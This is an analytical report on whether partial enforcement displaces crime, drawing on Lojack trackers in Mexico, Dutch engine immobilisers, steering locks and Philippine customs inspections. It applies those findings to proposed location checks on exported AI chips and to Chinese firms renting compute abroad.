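The company that brought Lojack to Mexico faced large set-up costs and did not know how many drivers would buy the system, so it offered Ford exclusive use for an agreed period. Ford paid a fixed amount per car, which covered the device, its installation and a year of the recovery service. Owners could then renew the service for about $100 a year. The programme began in 2001 with one model, the Windstar minivan, in the state of Jalisco. In 2002 it expanded to Mexico City and the nearby states of México and Morelos, and by 2003 it included nine models.

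The trackers were as well hidden as the American ones, but Ford's dealers heavily advertised which models had Lojack, so a thief who recognised a new Explorer could tell that it probably had a tracker. In *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, Van Ypersele and Hotte conclude from an economic model that observable protection of this kind always has a negative externality.

Ford charged the same price throughout the country, and anyone who bought one of these models in a Lojack state got the tracker automatically. The results therefore do not depend on which owners were cautious enough to choose a tracker. Ford executives told Gonzalez-Navarro that they had introduced the trackers to sell more cars, not to respond to theft. The models' market share did not rise, and Ford dropped the programme in 2006 to cut costs.

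### Four groups of cars

The theft data come from the Mexican Association of Insurance Companies, whose members have over 80% of the car insurance market. Gonzalez-Navarro matched all the thefts they reported from January 1999 to December 2004 with sales records. One data point might be how many of the Ford Explorers sold in Jalisco in 2002 were stolen in 2003. The 16,764 data points average 610 cars and 4.4 thefts a year, or about 7 thefts per 1,000 cars. All the cars were less than four years old.

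Gonzalez-Navarro divided the cars into four groups:

- programme models in Lojack states, which had trackers
- other models in Lojack states
- programme models in the other 28 states, where Ford sold them without trackers
- other models in those 28 states.

Comparing thefts of programme models in states with and without Lojack would be misleading, because displacement raises thefts in the states without it. Suppose thefts of a model fall from 100 to 60 in a state with trackers, and rise from 100 to 120 in a state without them because some thieves have moved. The trackers prevented 40 thefts in the first state, but 20 of those reappeared in the second, so the net reduction is 20. The comparison would show a gap of 60, three times the net reduction, and would hide the displacement. The comparison of American cities would have the same problem if thieves had moved from cities with Lojack to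 cities without it.

Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group with its own past. In simplified form, the equation is

expected thefts = cars sold × e^(model and state + trend + age + programme)

The "model and state" term accounts for thieves having always preferred some models and some places. "Trend" allows theft to change differently in each state, for instance because its police are improving, and "age" accounts for differences between new and older cars. The "programme" term is zero until Lojack arrives, then takes a separate value for each group. In the 28 states without Lojack, it starts when the nearest Lojack state gets the system. For cars with trackers, the value is −0.66. Since e^−0.66 is about 0.52, thefts of these cars were 52% of what the earlier pattern predicted, a fall of 48%.

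### Fewer thefts in some states, more in others

The standard errors in the table are a rough guide to uncertainty. If they are correct, the true value will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Group | Thefts a year before the programme | Change | Change in thefts a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme models, Lojack states | 247 | −48% | −119 (2) |
| Other models, Lojack states | 3,873 | −8% | −298 (236) |
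| Programme models, other states | 42 | +52% | +22 (5) |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +5% | +42 (49) |

Displaced thefts offset 22 of the 119-theft annual fall, or 18%, leaving a net reduction of 97 thefts a year if nothing changed for other models. The fall reflects fewer attempts rather than better recovery, because insurers record a theft even when police find the car.

Thefts of the same models fell where Lojack was installed and rose elsewhere, which is the best evidence that Lojack was responsible. Better locks should have reduced thefts throughout the country, and a national surge in demand for stolen Fords should have increased them everywhere. Gonzalez-Navarro also tested for national changes in each model's popularity, using the most distant states as a comparison group. The estimated reduction was then slightly smaller, at 43%, and the increase elsewhere was still 52%.

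Most of the extra thefts were in states near a Lojack state. For this analysis, Gonzalez-Navarro used a smaller sample of 5,185 data points and measured the distance from each state's capital to the capital of the nearest Lojack state. The ranges below come from the published standard errors.

| Distance | Change in thefts of programme models | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 320 km | +156% | +55% to +324% |
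| 320–933 km | +46% | −26% to +188% |
| Over 933 km | +11% | −26% to +65% |

The nearest states clearly had a larger increase than the most distant ones. The estimate for the middle group is too uncertain to distinguish it from either. Thefts of other models showed no clear change at any distance.

Some thieves may have turned to different crimes. Theft convictions rose by about 10% in Lojack states, but this test used only 28 data points, and the rise could be due to chance. If the rise was real, Lojack might have helped convict car thieves, or thieves might have begun stealing other things. The conviction records do not separate car theft from other theft, so it is unclear which happened. Kidnapping and drug convictions showed no clear change.

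### Why the same models?

Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the pattern of thefts to demand for parts. Someone repairing a Windstar needs Windstar parts, so a shop that can no longer get stolen Windstars in Mexico City has reason to look for them in the next state. A thief who only wants a getaway car can take any model, and would find an unprotected one in the same city. Thefts of the same models increased elsewhere, with no clear increase in thefts of other models, which fits the parts explanation better.

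In an online appendix, Gonzalez-Navarro also looks separately at models of the same type as those in the programme, such as other companies' minivans and SUVs. Thefts of these models fell slightly compared with other types, though they should have risen most if thieves simply wanted a similar vehicle.

In the 2008 working paper, Gonzalez-Navarro found no increase in thefts of slightly older Windstars without trackers. This fits the explanation less well, because those cars should be the closest substitutes for new Windstars with trackers in the same city. The estimate was 22 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 35. Thieves may have been unsure when each model got its tracker and so avoided the older cars too. In that case, the advertising would have protected some cars without trackers, as hidden trackers did in the United States.

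Later evidence also suggests that demand for parts does not drive all car theft in Mexico. According to *Analyzing Car Thefts and Recoveries with Connections to Modeling Origin-Destination Point Patterns* (2017), police in Neza, part of the Mexico City area, said that the black market was not the main purpose of car theft there and suggested that thieves might need a car to move stolen goods. But this evidence comes from one locality a decade later, and the data on Ford's programme cover only new, insured cars, whose parts are probably worth more.

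If demand for parts does explain the pattern, displacement depends on whether buyers can use a substitute. A Windstar door fits only a Windstar, but a developer can often run the same program on another Nvidia model, though perhaps more slowly. Verifying the location of only some chip models could therefore cause more displacement to other models than Ford's programme did.

### How certain is the 18%?

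The published standard errors imply that the displaced share for programme models is between about 10% and 27%, but the standard error for the 119 prevented thefts is implausibly small. The working paper, which used more models and more months of data, included only about 700 thefts of cars with trackers. Chance alone would make a count that size uncertain by about 4%, but the published standard error is less than 2%.

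The likely reason is that only four states had Lojack. The usual formula estimates uncertainty from how much the states differ, and four states provide little information about that. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated giving four units a treatment that had no effect and compared them with 100 untreated units. A test that should have reported an effect 5% of the time did so 16% of the time. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for researchers, warns that adding more untreated groups does not solve the problem.

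The fall in theft is large enough to hold up despite this criticism, though the precision of the main result is unreliable. Gonzalez-Navarro's alternative analysis, which uses distant states for comparison, has a standard error ten times that of the main result and still implies a fall of between 19% and 60%.

The increase in other states is less certain because it amounts to less than one extra theft per state per year. It also depends on the assumption about what would have happened without Lojack. Without any allowance for local trends, the increase is 31% and the displaced share is about 11%. With a straight-line trend, they are 63% and about 23%. The published estimate of the displaced share, 18%, uses a curved trend, which is hard to fit reliably to six years of data. Thefts of programme models were fairly flat before Lojack arrived, which eases this concern somewhat, but the "before"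 period around Mexico City lasted only three years.

A larger uncertainty is whether thefts of other models rose. These models accounted for about 4,700 thefts a year before the programme, so a rise of about 2% would have cancelled the net reduction of 97. The study could not reliably detect a change that small. Programme models made up only 6.5% of sales in Lojack states, and Gonzalez-Navarro acknowledged in 2008 that even complete displacement to other models in those states would be hard to see. The working paper estimated 762 more thefts of other models a year, with a standard error of 746. The published paper estimated 298 fewer, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

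The two versions also differ about other models in states without Lojack, and this has a large effect on the displaced share.

| Version | Thefts prevented | Extra thefts counted | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, programme models only | 119 | 22 | 18% |
| Published, all models | 119 | 64 | 54% |
| 2008, programme models only | 152 | 42 | 28% |
| 2008, all models | 152 | 158 | 104% |

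The 2008 rows count only the 19 states nearest to those with Lojack, because the increases farther away were not statistically significant. Gonzalez-Navarro concluded in 2008 that displacement was almost total and that the programme was a net loss to society, since trackers cost money and had only moved theft around. In the 2013 analysis, the increase in other models was no longer statistically significant, and the published 18% leaves it out. That analysis covered nine programme models instead of 13, used data that ended eight months earlier, and applied a different statistical method. Any of these changes could have contributed to the different result.

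For programme models alone, the versions give broadly similar displaced shares of roughly a fifth to a quarter. For all models, the published standard errors are consistent with anything from no displacement to more than 100%, so 18% can't be taken as the total displacement from a visible precaution. Gonzalez-Navarro's replication files (2013) are public, so other researchers could reanalyse the data with methods designed for a small number of treated states.

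Using only insurance records creates two further problems. First, if Lojack made owners less likely to insure their cars, reported thefts would fall even if actual thefts did not. Gonzalez-Navarro found no sign of this, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a change of 40 percentage points in either direction. It is more reassuring that buyers financed about 70% of new cars with loans, which required insurance. Second, thieves may have turned to uninsured or older cars, which would not appear in the data. Displacement to those cars would make the true share higher.

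The data also cover a short period, at most the first two years for the eight of nine models that joined only in 2003. Thieves and parts dealers might need longer to build up business in another state. Thieves might also learn to find and remove trackers and then return to the protected models, which would shrink both the reduction and the displacement.

### Did every car need a working tracker?

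When the free year of service ended, about 60% of owners renewed, and a year later 40% still had the service. Thieves could not tell who had stopped paying, so Lojack became partly unobservable again among the advertised models. Coverage among those models was still much higher than the roughly 2% in the United States.

In the 2008 working paper, deterrence did not weaken as coverage fell. Thefts were 53% lower than expected in a car's first year, 50% lower in its second and 63% lower in its third, when only 40% of cars had the service. The published version supports this finding only in part, because it omits the third year and reports a smaller reduction with 60% coverage (44%) than with full coverage (51%).

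The published figures do not rule out a proportional decline. If deterrence had fallen in proportion to coverage, the second-year reduction would have been about 31%, which is within the range of 23% to 60% implied by the standard error. The third-year result in the working paper is stronger evidence against a proportional decline, but only cars sold by August 2003 were old enough to be included.

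Gonzalez-Navarro thinks that most of the deterrence may come from the first few per cent of cars with trackers, as Ayres and Levitt's results also suggest. The 2008 paper proposed that governments could give trackers to a random share of car owners, instead of requiring one in every car as Mexico City officials were then trying to do. But thieves may not have known that owners could let the service lapse, as Gonzalez-Navarro acknowledges. If so, they still believed that every one of these cars had a working tracker, and the results are weak evidence about partial coverage. This would matter for chips if a regulator wanted to save money by checking a random sample of each model. Smugglers would probably learn about the sampling, so it would work only if a moderate chance of a check was enough to deter them.

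## How often does enforcement move crime or smuggling elsewhere?

In most published studies, crime prevention displaces less crime than it prevents, and researchers often find no displacement. But these studies mainly concern burglars, vandals and street robbers, who have less reason to persist than organised smugglers. Two cases closer to chip smuggling show more displacement. After the European Union made an anti-theft device compulsory on new cars, the theft rate of older cars in the Netherlands rose by about 30%. When the Philippines closed a customs loophole, importers moved so much trade to another channel that total duty avoidance did not detectably fall.

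### Reviews of crime prevention studies

*Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994) reviewed 55 publications: 49 evaluations of apparently successful prevention measures and six sets of interviews with offenders. Twenty-two found no displacement, and six of those found that the benefits spread to unprotected targets. The other 33 found some displacement. Hesseling concluded that displacement was never complete and was usually limited.

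The review relied on each study's own conclusion about whether displacement had occurred, which makes some of the classifications doubtful. After a police campaign in Washington DC, for example, reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. Hesseling lists this as a case without displacement because the original researchers concluded there was none. If every extra suburban offence had come from the city, 45% of the city's reduction would have been displacement. Suburban crime may have been rising anyway, but the figures do not rule out displacement.

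Guerette and Bowers's larger 2009 review, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises in *The Evidence on Displacement*, covers 102 evaluations that allowed some test for displacement. Most allowed several, such as whether burglars had moved to the next neighbourhood and whether they had taken up car theft, for a total of about 570 tests.

| What might change | Tests | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion of benefits |
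|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of tests that found signs of displacement, and it doesn't measure how many crimes moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the increase in crime nearby with the reduction in the protected area in only 13 studies. In those, when crime did move nearby, the increase was smaller on average than the reduction. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the percentages only as a general guide.

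Nearly half the tests checked for movement to another place, usually nearby. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon. Researchers have studied changes of target and method much less, though these matter more for a check that covers only some chips. Only 49 tests checked for a change of method, and 38 of them found no sign of one.

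These averages may understate displacement in an organised trade. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that offenders who want money are more likely to look for another crime that pays similarly, and that career criminals are more likely to persist than opportunists. Many street offenders also stay close to places they know, whereas a smuggling network that already ships goods through several countries may find it fairly easy to use another one. Researchers are also less likely to notice that kind of move, because they don't have the new jurisdiction's records.

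Interviews with burglars show that persistence can vary widely even within one type of crime. In a British study of 128 imprisoned burglars, 43% of those who had been unable to complete a burglary said they then committed one elsewhere, and 41% said they gave up, at least temporarily. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who had failed to break into a house chose another target. Both studies interviewed fairly committed offenders, so Hesseling doubts that the results apply to offenders in general. Professional smugglers are probably more like these burglars than like the average shoplifter.

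### Security rules that cover only new cars

A location check that applied only to newly exported chips would leave millions of older ones unchecked. Car makers and regulators have created the same situation several times by adding security devices only to new cars.

*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes the different ways West Germany and Britain introduced steering locks. West Germany required every car, including those already on the road, to have an anti-theft device by mid-1962. Vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Britain required locks only on new cars, starting in 1971. New cars' share of thefts in the study sample fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. The original British study, *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew,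 Clarke and Hough, 1980), recommended securing a whole class of cars at once.

The comparison is suggestive, but the countries differed in other ways and the British increase may have had other causes. The German rule also did not cover mopeds with a top speed below 25 km/h, and thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew until they made up 70% of all vehicle thefts in 1980. Webb could not tell whether thieves had switched from cars to unprotected mopeds or steering locks worked badly on two-wheeled vehicles.

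Engine immobilisers give better evidence, because researchers could compare many car models that adopted them at different times. The European Union decided in November 1995 to require them in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting them before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. For 24 common models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5 series, it calculates theft rates by car age and year. This gives 3,597 data points, one of which might be the theft rate of five-year-old Volkswagen Golfs in 2001. It then compares cars built before and after the immobiliser became standard in each model, adjusting for differences between models, car age and national changes in theft.

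Van Ours and Vollaard's main result is that an immobiliser reduced a car's theft risk by 72%, that the risk to older cars without one rose by 26%, and that the net reduction was therefore 46%. Like the study of Ford's programme in Mexico, theirs estimates changes in logarithms, but they quote these as if they were percentages. In true percentages, the theft rate of cars with immobilisers was about 37% lower than that of unprotected cars before the change, and the rate for older cars rose by 30%. The 72% becomes 51%, but that figure includes displaced thefts, because it compares protected cars with older cars whose own risk had risen.

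The version published three years later, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall reduction in car theft at 40% after allowing for displacement. Preventing one theft required protecting 34 cars at about €50 each, or €1,700 in total. That is much less than most estimates of what a car theft costs society.

The effect on total theft should depend on how many cars have immobilisers. Suppose that thieves would steal 100 cars a year if no cars had them, that all cars start with the same risk, and that the converted estimates apply throughout.

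| Share of cars with an immobiliser | Thefts of protected cars | Thefts of older cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 32 | 65 | 97 |
| 90% | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| 100% | 63 | 0 | 63 |

On these assumptions, almost all the benefit comes in the second half of the changeover. The real path was probably smoother, because the increase for older cars is an average over the whole period. That estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error consistent with anything from no increase to about 68%. But the table shows why a rule for new units can look disappointing at first even if it eventually works well. Immobilisers spread more slowly in the United States, where about a third of cars had one by 2010, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. Farrell found that theft of new, secure cars in the United States fell before theft of older cars.

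Thieves cannot see an immobiliser from the street, but they could often guess which cars had one. Dutch number plates reveal a car's age, and some models changed shape at about the time immobilisers became standard. For example, Peugeot replaced the 205, which had never had an immobiliser as standard, with the 206 in 1998. Fewer thefts seem to have shifted to the last cars built without immobilisers, which looked most like the protected ones. This fits the Lojack studies, in which hidden trackers also protected cars without them, while advertised trackers moved some thefts to other states.

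The benefit was also much smaller for expensive cars. The estimated reduction, converted to percentages, was about 50% for small, cheap models, a little under 30% for middle-sized ones and 15% for executive cars, though the estimate for executive cars could be due to chance. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders, who usually take cheap cars, gave up more readily than professionals who stole cars for resale or parts. Some thieves learned to defeat the device about ten years after it appeared. Theft of later cars had not noticeably risen again by the end of the study in 2008, but chip smugglers have more money at stake and may adapt faster.

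A rule that covers only new units does not always displace crime. Vollaard and van Ours (2011) studied a Dutch building code that required burglar-resistant doors and windows in new homes. Burglary of those homes fell by 26%, and they found no evidence that crime shifted to older homes, bicycle theft or theft from cars. But older homes are such a large group that researchers could easily miss a shift to them, as with other car models in Mexico. If new homes were 5% of all homes and had an average burglary risk, moving every prevented burglary to an older home would raise the risk there by only 1.4%.

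### Customs inspections in the Philippines

Import duties provided almost a third of the Philippine government's tax revenue in the mid-1990s. Importers had several ways to avoid them, including declaring that goods were worth less than they were. The government therefore hired private companies to inspect shipments before they left the exporting country and report their value. Philippine customs officers still collected the duty and could ignore the inspectors' reports.

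In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) examined what happened when the government extended these inspections. From November 1989 to February 1992, they applied to imports from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large orders into small shipments or undervaluing goods slightly over the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November, both times without warning.

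Importers reacted quickly. After the first change, shipments from the inspected countries worth between $500 and $2,500 became much more common, and after the second they declined just as sharply. Imports from other countries, which needed no inspection, showed neither change. They also provide a comparison for the longer-term effects:

| Share of imports by value | Inspected countries, before | Inspected countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
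|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

An export processing zone is an area where licensed factories can import materials without paying duty to make goods for export. The government had exempted imports to these zones from inspection. Some of the goods reportedly ended up illegally on the domestic market. Other companies may have moved their factories into a zone and become legally exempt. In either case, the government lost the duty.

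Yang estimates, giving more weight to the largest trade flows, that small shipments fell by 1.7% of total imports from the inspected countries and that zone shipments rose by 2.7%. Together with shipments under $500, these channels grew by 1.0% of imports, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 1.6% to a rise of 3.6%. Yang concludes that the data are consistent with no change in total avoidance. Because they are also consistent with a substantial reduction or an increase, the study does not show that displacement was exactly complete. It does show that importers used the zones as an alternative on a large scale, and they may also have used other methods that leave no trace in customs records.

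Yang argues that importers switched to the zones only after the reform because the two methods had different kinds of costs. Small shipments needed little preparation, but each one required its own packaging and documents. Using a zone required a licensed factory, or an arrangement with one, but after that each shipment cost little.

In an invented example based on Yang's model, small shipments cost an importer 60 cents for every dollar of duty avoided. A zone costs $50,000 to set up and then 10 cents per dollar. If the duty at stake is D, the importer keeps

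- 0.4 × D with small shipments
- 0.9 × D − $50,000 with a zone.

The zone is better than small shipments only when the duty at stake, D, is above $100,000. If the government makes small shipments useless for avoiding duty, an importer with $40,000 at stake stops avoiding it, because a zone would lose money. An importer with $90,000 at stake switches to a zone and keeps $31,000 instead of $36,000, a loss of only $5,000. If that importer's business then grows, the zone is cheaper to expand than small shipments were.

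The model predicts more switching where tariffs and import volumes are higher, because both raise the amount at stake. Yang found this pattern across 21 groups of products. For paper products, which had a roughly average volume of imports, a tariff ten percentage points higher would have increased the shift to zones by 1.6% of imports. The pattern also helps rule out the possibility that importers used the zones merely to avoid waiting for an inspector, since they should then have used them as readily for goods with low tariffs.

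Yang estimates that the reform lost the government $36.8 million in its first 15 months. The government gained about $24.6 million, mostly from duty on small shipments, but spent $28 million on extra inspections and lost $33.3 million in duty on goods that went to the zones. The last figure assumes that importers would otherwise have paid the average tariff in full on those goods, so the loss was smaller if they had already been avoiding some of that duty. Even with no lost duty, the extra inspections would have cost slightly more than the reform brought in.

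The inspection programme failed to close this one loophole, but other evidence suggests that it did some good overall. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, by Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, found that it reduced fraud in the Philippines. Yang's companion study, *Integrity for Hire* (2008), found that countries collected much more import duty after introducing such programmes, while the growth of their other tax revenues barely changed. So independent information about shipments can help a weak customs service, but checking more shipments in one channel may achieve little while another remains exempt.

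### Ship transponders

Offenders can also respond to tracking by turning it off. Most large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, but it was originally meant to prevent collisions, and crews can switch it off. *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) identified more than 55,000 gaps in fishing vessels' broadcasts between 2017 and 2019 that were probably deliberate. The gaps concealed up to 6% of the vessels' activity.

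Some of these crews may have been fishing illegally, but others probably wanted to hide a good fishing ground from competitors or their position from pirates. The location of a gap helps investigators tell the difference. Many gaps occurred near the edges of national waters, where a vessel could cross the boundary unseen, and near places where ships transfer their catches at sea. In May 2020 the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard advised ship registries, insurers and port operators to look into ships that appeared to have switched off their transponders, because this was a possible sign of sanctions evasion. They acknowledged that a captain might have a legitimate reason to do so, such as avoiding pirates.

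Vessels that never appear in the tracking data are a bigger problem than those that disappear temporarily. In *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to estimate that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems, in many cases because no law required them to broadcast. A regulator who checked only for gaps in tracked vessels' signals would miss most of the fleet.

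### When is displacement most likely?

Displacement requires a substitute that pays nearly as well. New York's buses began accepting only exact fares in 1969, so drivers no longer carried change, and bus robberies fell by 98%. Subway robberies, which had been growing by 46% a year, then grew by 92%, which suggests that some robbers moved to the subway. But when police closed a street market for marijuana in Newport News, Virginia, none of its dealers turned up at the nearby heroin market. They may have lacked the suppliers and customers to switch to heroin.

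The difficulty of switching also matters, but only relative to the profit. In Finsbury Park, London, policing and road closures together almost eliminated street prostitution, with little sign that it moved elsewhere. Many of the women had travelled in by train for the day and were not strongly committed to the work. A similar effort in another part of London displaced the trade because the women there were more committed. Switching was much harder for the Philippine importers than for either group, but they still switched when enough duty was at stake.

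According to Yang, organised offenders can more easily pay these costs because they are less likely to be short of money. Displacement can also make an illegal trade more expensive without making it much smaller, as people-smuggling across the US-Mexico border shows. *Effects of enforcement on illegal markets* (2008) found that tighter US enforcement raised smugglers' prices by only 17% and did not reduce demand for their services. It pushed migrants towards remote crossings, where the journey took longer and was more likely to kill them. The change of route added $140 to the cost of migrating, more than twice the effect of enforcement on smugglers' prices.

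Criminals can find substitutes more easily when a measure protects only some targets. Hesseling noted that most of the measures that displaced no crime covered a whole neighbourhood, city or country. In Australia, as some bank branches improved their security, robbers moved to less protected branches in the same area, and a branch was more likely to be robbed if its competitors employed guards. Robbers did not appear to move to shops or petrol stations, so protecting every bank might have prevented most of the displacement, even without extra security at those businesses.

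Partial coverage can work well when offenders do not know how far it extends. An English bus company put real or dummy cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers and publicised them in schools and on television. Vandalism fell across the whole fleet, apparently because children thought most buses had cameras or were unsure which did. The school visits may also have reduced vandalism independently of the cameras.

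A New Jersey electronics retailer had a similar result when it began counting its camcorders and video recorders every day to stop employees stealing them, a measure much like the inventory checks in the Chip Security Act. Losses of those products stopped, and employees also stole fewer portable CD players and car stereos, which the company was not counting daily. The thieves could easily have switched to these products, but may have feared that the company was watching those too. It would be harder to keep chip smugglers unsure which products are checked, since the regulations would have to tell exporters which models needed a check.

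## Which chips and which computing power would stay outside the check?

Location checks under the Chip Security Act would cover advanced chips exported after the rules take effect. They would mostly miss chips already abroad and would not apply to chips too weak for the controls or chips that Chinese companies design themselves. They also could not detect Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries, because the rented chips are where they should be. A rented chip provides as much computing power as a smuggled one. Renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences to supply chips for larger rental arrangements.

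### Chips sold before the checks begin

A company in Malaysia that bought chips in 2025 and kept them would have no new duty under the Act, though Commerce could require a check if the company later sold them. Many chips are in this position, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that smugglers had probably moved into China by the end of 2025.

The H100 prototype suggests that a software update could cover some existing chips, although Nvidia's current attestation service could cover only the newest ones. Older models such as the A100 may lack the necessary security functions.

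Persuading owners to install the update would be harder than writing it. Nvidia can make enrolment a condition of future orders, as it is starting to do with foreign neoclouds. This gives owners who want more chips a reason to agree, unless they hold smuggled chips and buy from brokers.

BIS has so far avoided interfering with chips already running. In May 2026 it issued guidance on sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, but it did not require data centres to stop using the chips or cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

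Older chips will matter less as newer ones replace them. Matching one B200 in 8-bit arithmetic takes seven or eight A100s, which together use about three times as much electricity. But location checks could look ineffective for their first few years because many chips in use would still lack them, just as car immobilisers could look ineffective while most cars lacked them.

### Weaker chips and licensed sales to China

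BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a low enough TPP can be sold to most buyers without a licence.

Nvidia has designed chips for China to fit under the limits. One of them, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, though its fast memory partly makes up for this when running trained models. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 anyway, then agreed that summer to grant licences. So a chip below the threshold can lose its exemption even if its performance hasn't changed.

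Stronger chips can also reach China lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case license reviews, which began in January. They apply to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The B200 has a TPP of more than 35,000, well above the limit.

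The licences limit both the number of chips and their use. Under the Federal Register text, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive up to 200,000. Measured by 8-bit computing power, those 200,000 chips would equal nearly a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling over two years.

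Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to the law firm Fenwick, exporters must verify that neither the buyer nor anyone renting the chips will give prohibited users remote access to a model trained on those chips.

Licensed chips also cost more. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), they must pass laboratory tests in the United States before going to China, and chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country for testing. The tariff on a $40,000 chip would be $10,000.

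Lawful chip sales to China are substantial. H200 sales there started slowly, but Nvidia had $2.4 billion in revenue from less advanced chips in China in a recent quarter. That total could include H200s as well as weaker models, so it doesn't measure how much computing power the chips supplied.

Large H200 sales to China would also make location checks harder to interpret, because a reply from China would no longer suggest that someone had smuggled the chip. BIS would have to establish whether the chip was at the approved site, and pings are often too imprecise for that. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s although it was on a US export blacklist, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Location alone would not show whether a smuggler had brought those chips into China or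 a licensed buyer had passed them on.

### Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies can also buy chips designed in China, which US location checks would not cover. These chips are generally weaker than Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950, with about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. Developers also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and Chinese factories have limited access to the best manufacturing equipment.

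*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites a data-centre expert who says Chinese AI chips still need time to mature. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai that China would build new computing centres with domestic servers next year anyway, even if progress was slower and returns were lower, because no major internet company could risk falling behind.

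If so, the controls would have partly succeeded, since their targets would get less computing power for their money. But the same insider expects the switch to speed up the development of China's chip industry. The benefit to the United States could therefore shrink over time, as it could with any control that makes Nvidia's chips harder to get.

US rules do affect Chinese chips in some ways. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could break US export law. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the November 2026 rule made it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made abroad through shell companies. He expects Congress to ban selling China some of the machines it needs to make advanced chips itself.

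### Why a location check cannot detect renting

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 B200s in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload a program and training data, and download the finished model several weeks later. Meanwhile, every chip answers its pings from Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds. The check has worked as intended, since it has confirmed that the chips are genuine and in Malaysia.

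That exchange does not depend on whose program the chip is running. An inspector who read the serial numbers would also find every chip in its place. Distance hardly affects the user, because the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the building. A slower connection to Shanghai mainly delays the engineers' commands. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) explains that the November rule addresses such cases, in which restricted users get computing power without receiving the chips.

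To detect renting, a regulator needs to see the data centre's contracts and find out who ultimately owns each customer. A location check can help only indirectly, by confirming how many chips a data centre has. The regulator can then compare that number with the capacity the operator says it has rented out.

The known leasing deals are large. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion in deals with Chinese customers including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under these deals, Tencent alone is due to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each is about as fast as a B200 in 8-bit arithmetic, they provide about 15,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of the computing power Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. Megaspeed also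 rented out many of its chips to Chinese customers.

The South-East Asian market for such services should exceed $10 billion this year, according to a Chinese research academy cited by Yicai Global. The figure includes customers from every country, so it is only an upper limit on what Chinese companies spend there. It can't be converted directly into a number of chips, because customers also pay for electricity, buildings and the operator's profit.

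Renting was legal because BIS did not regard it as an export. In 2009 it issued an opinion that the export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip it could not lawfully buy.

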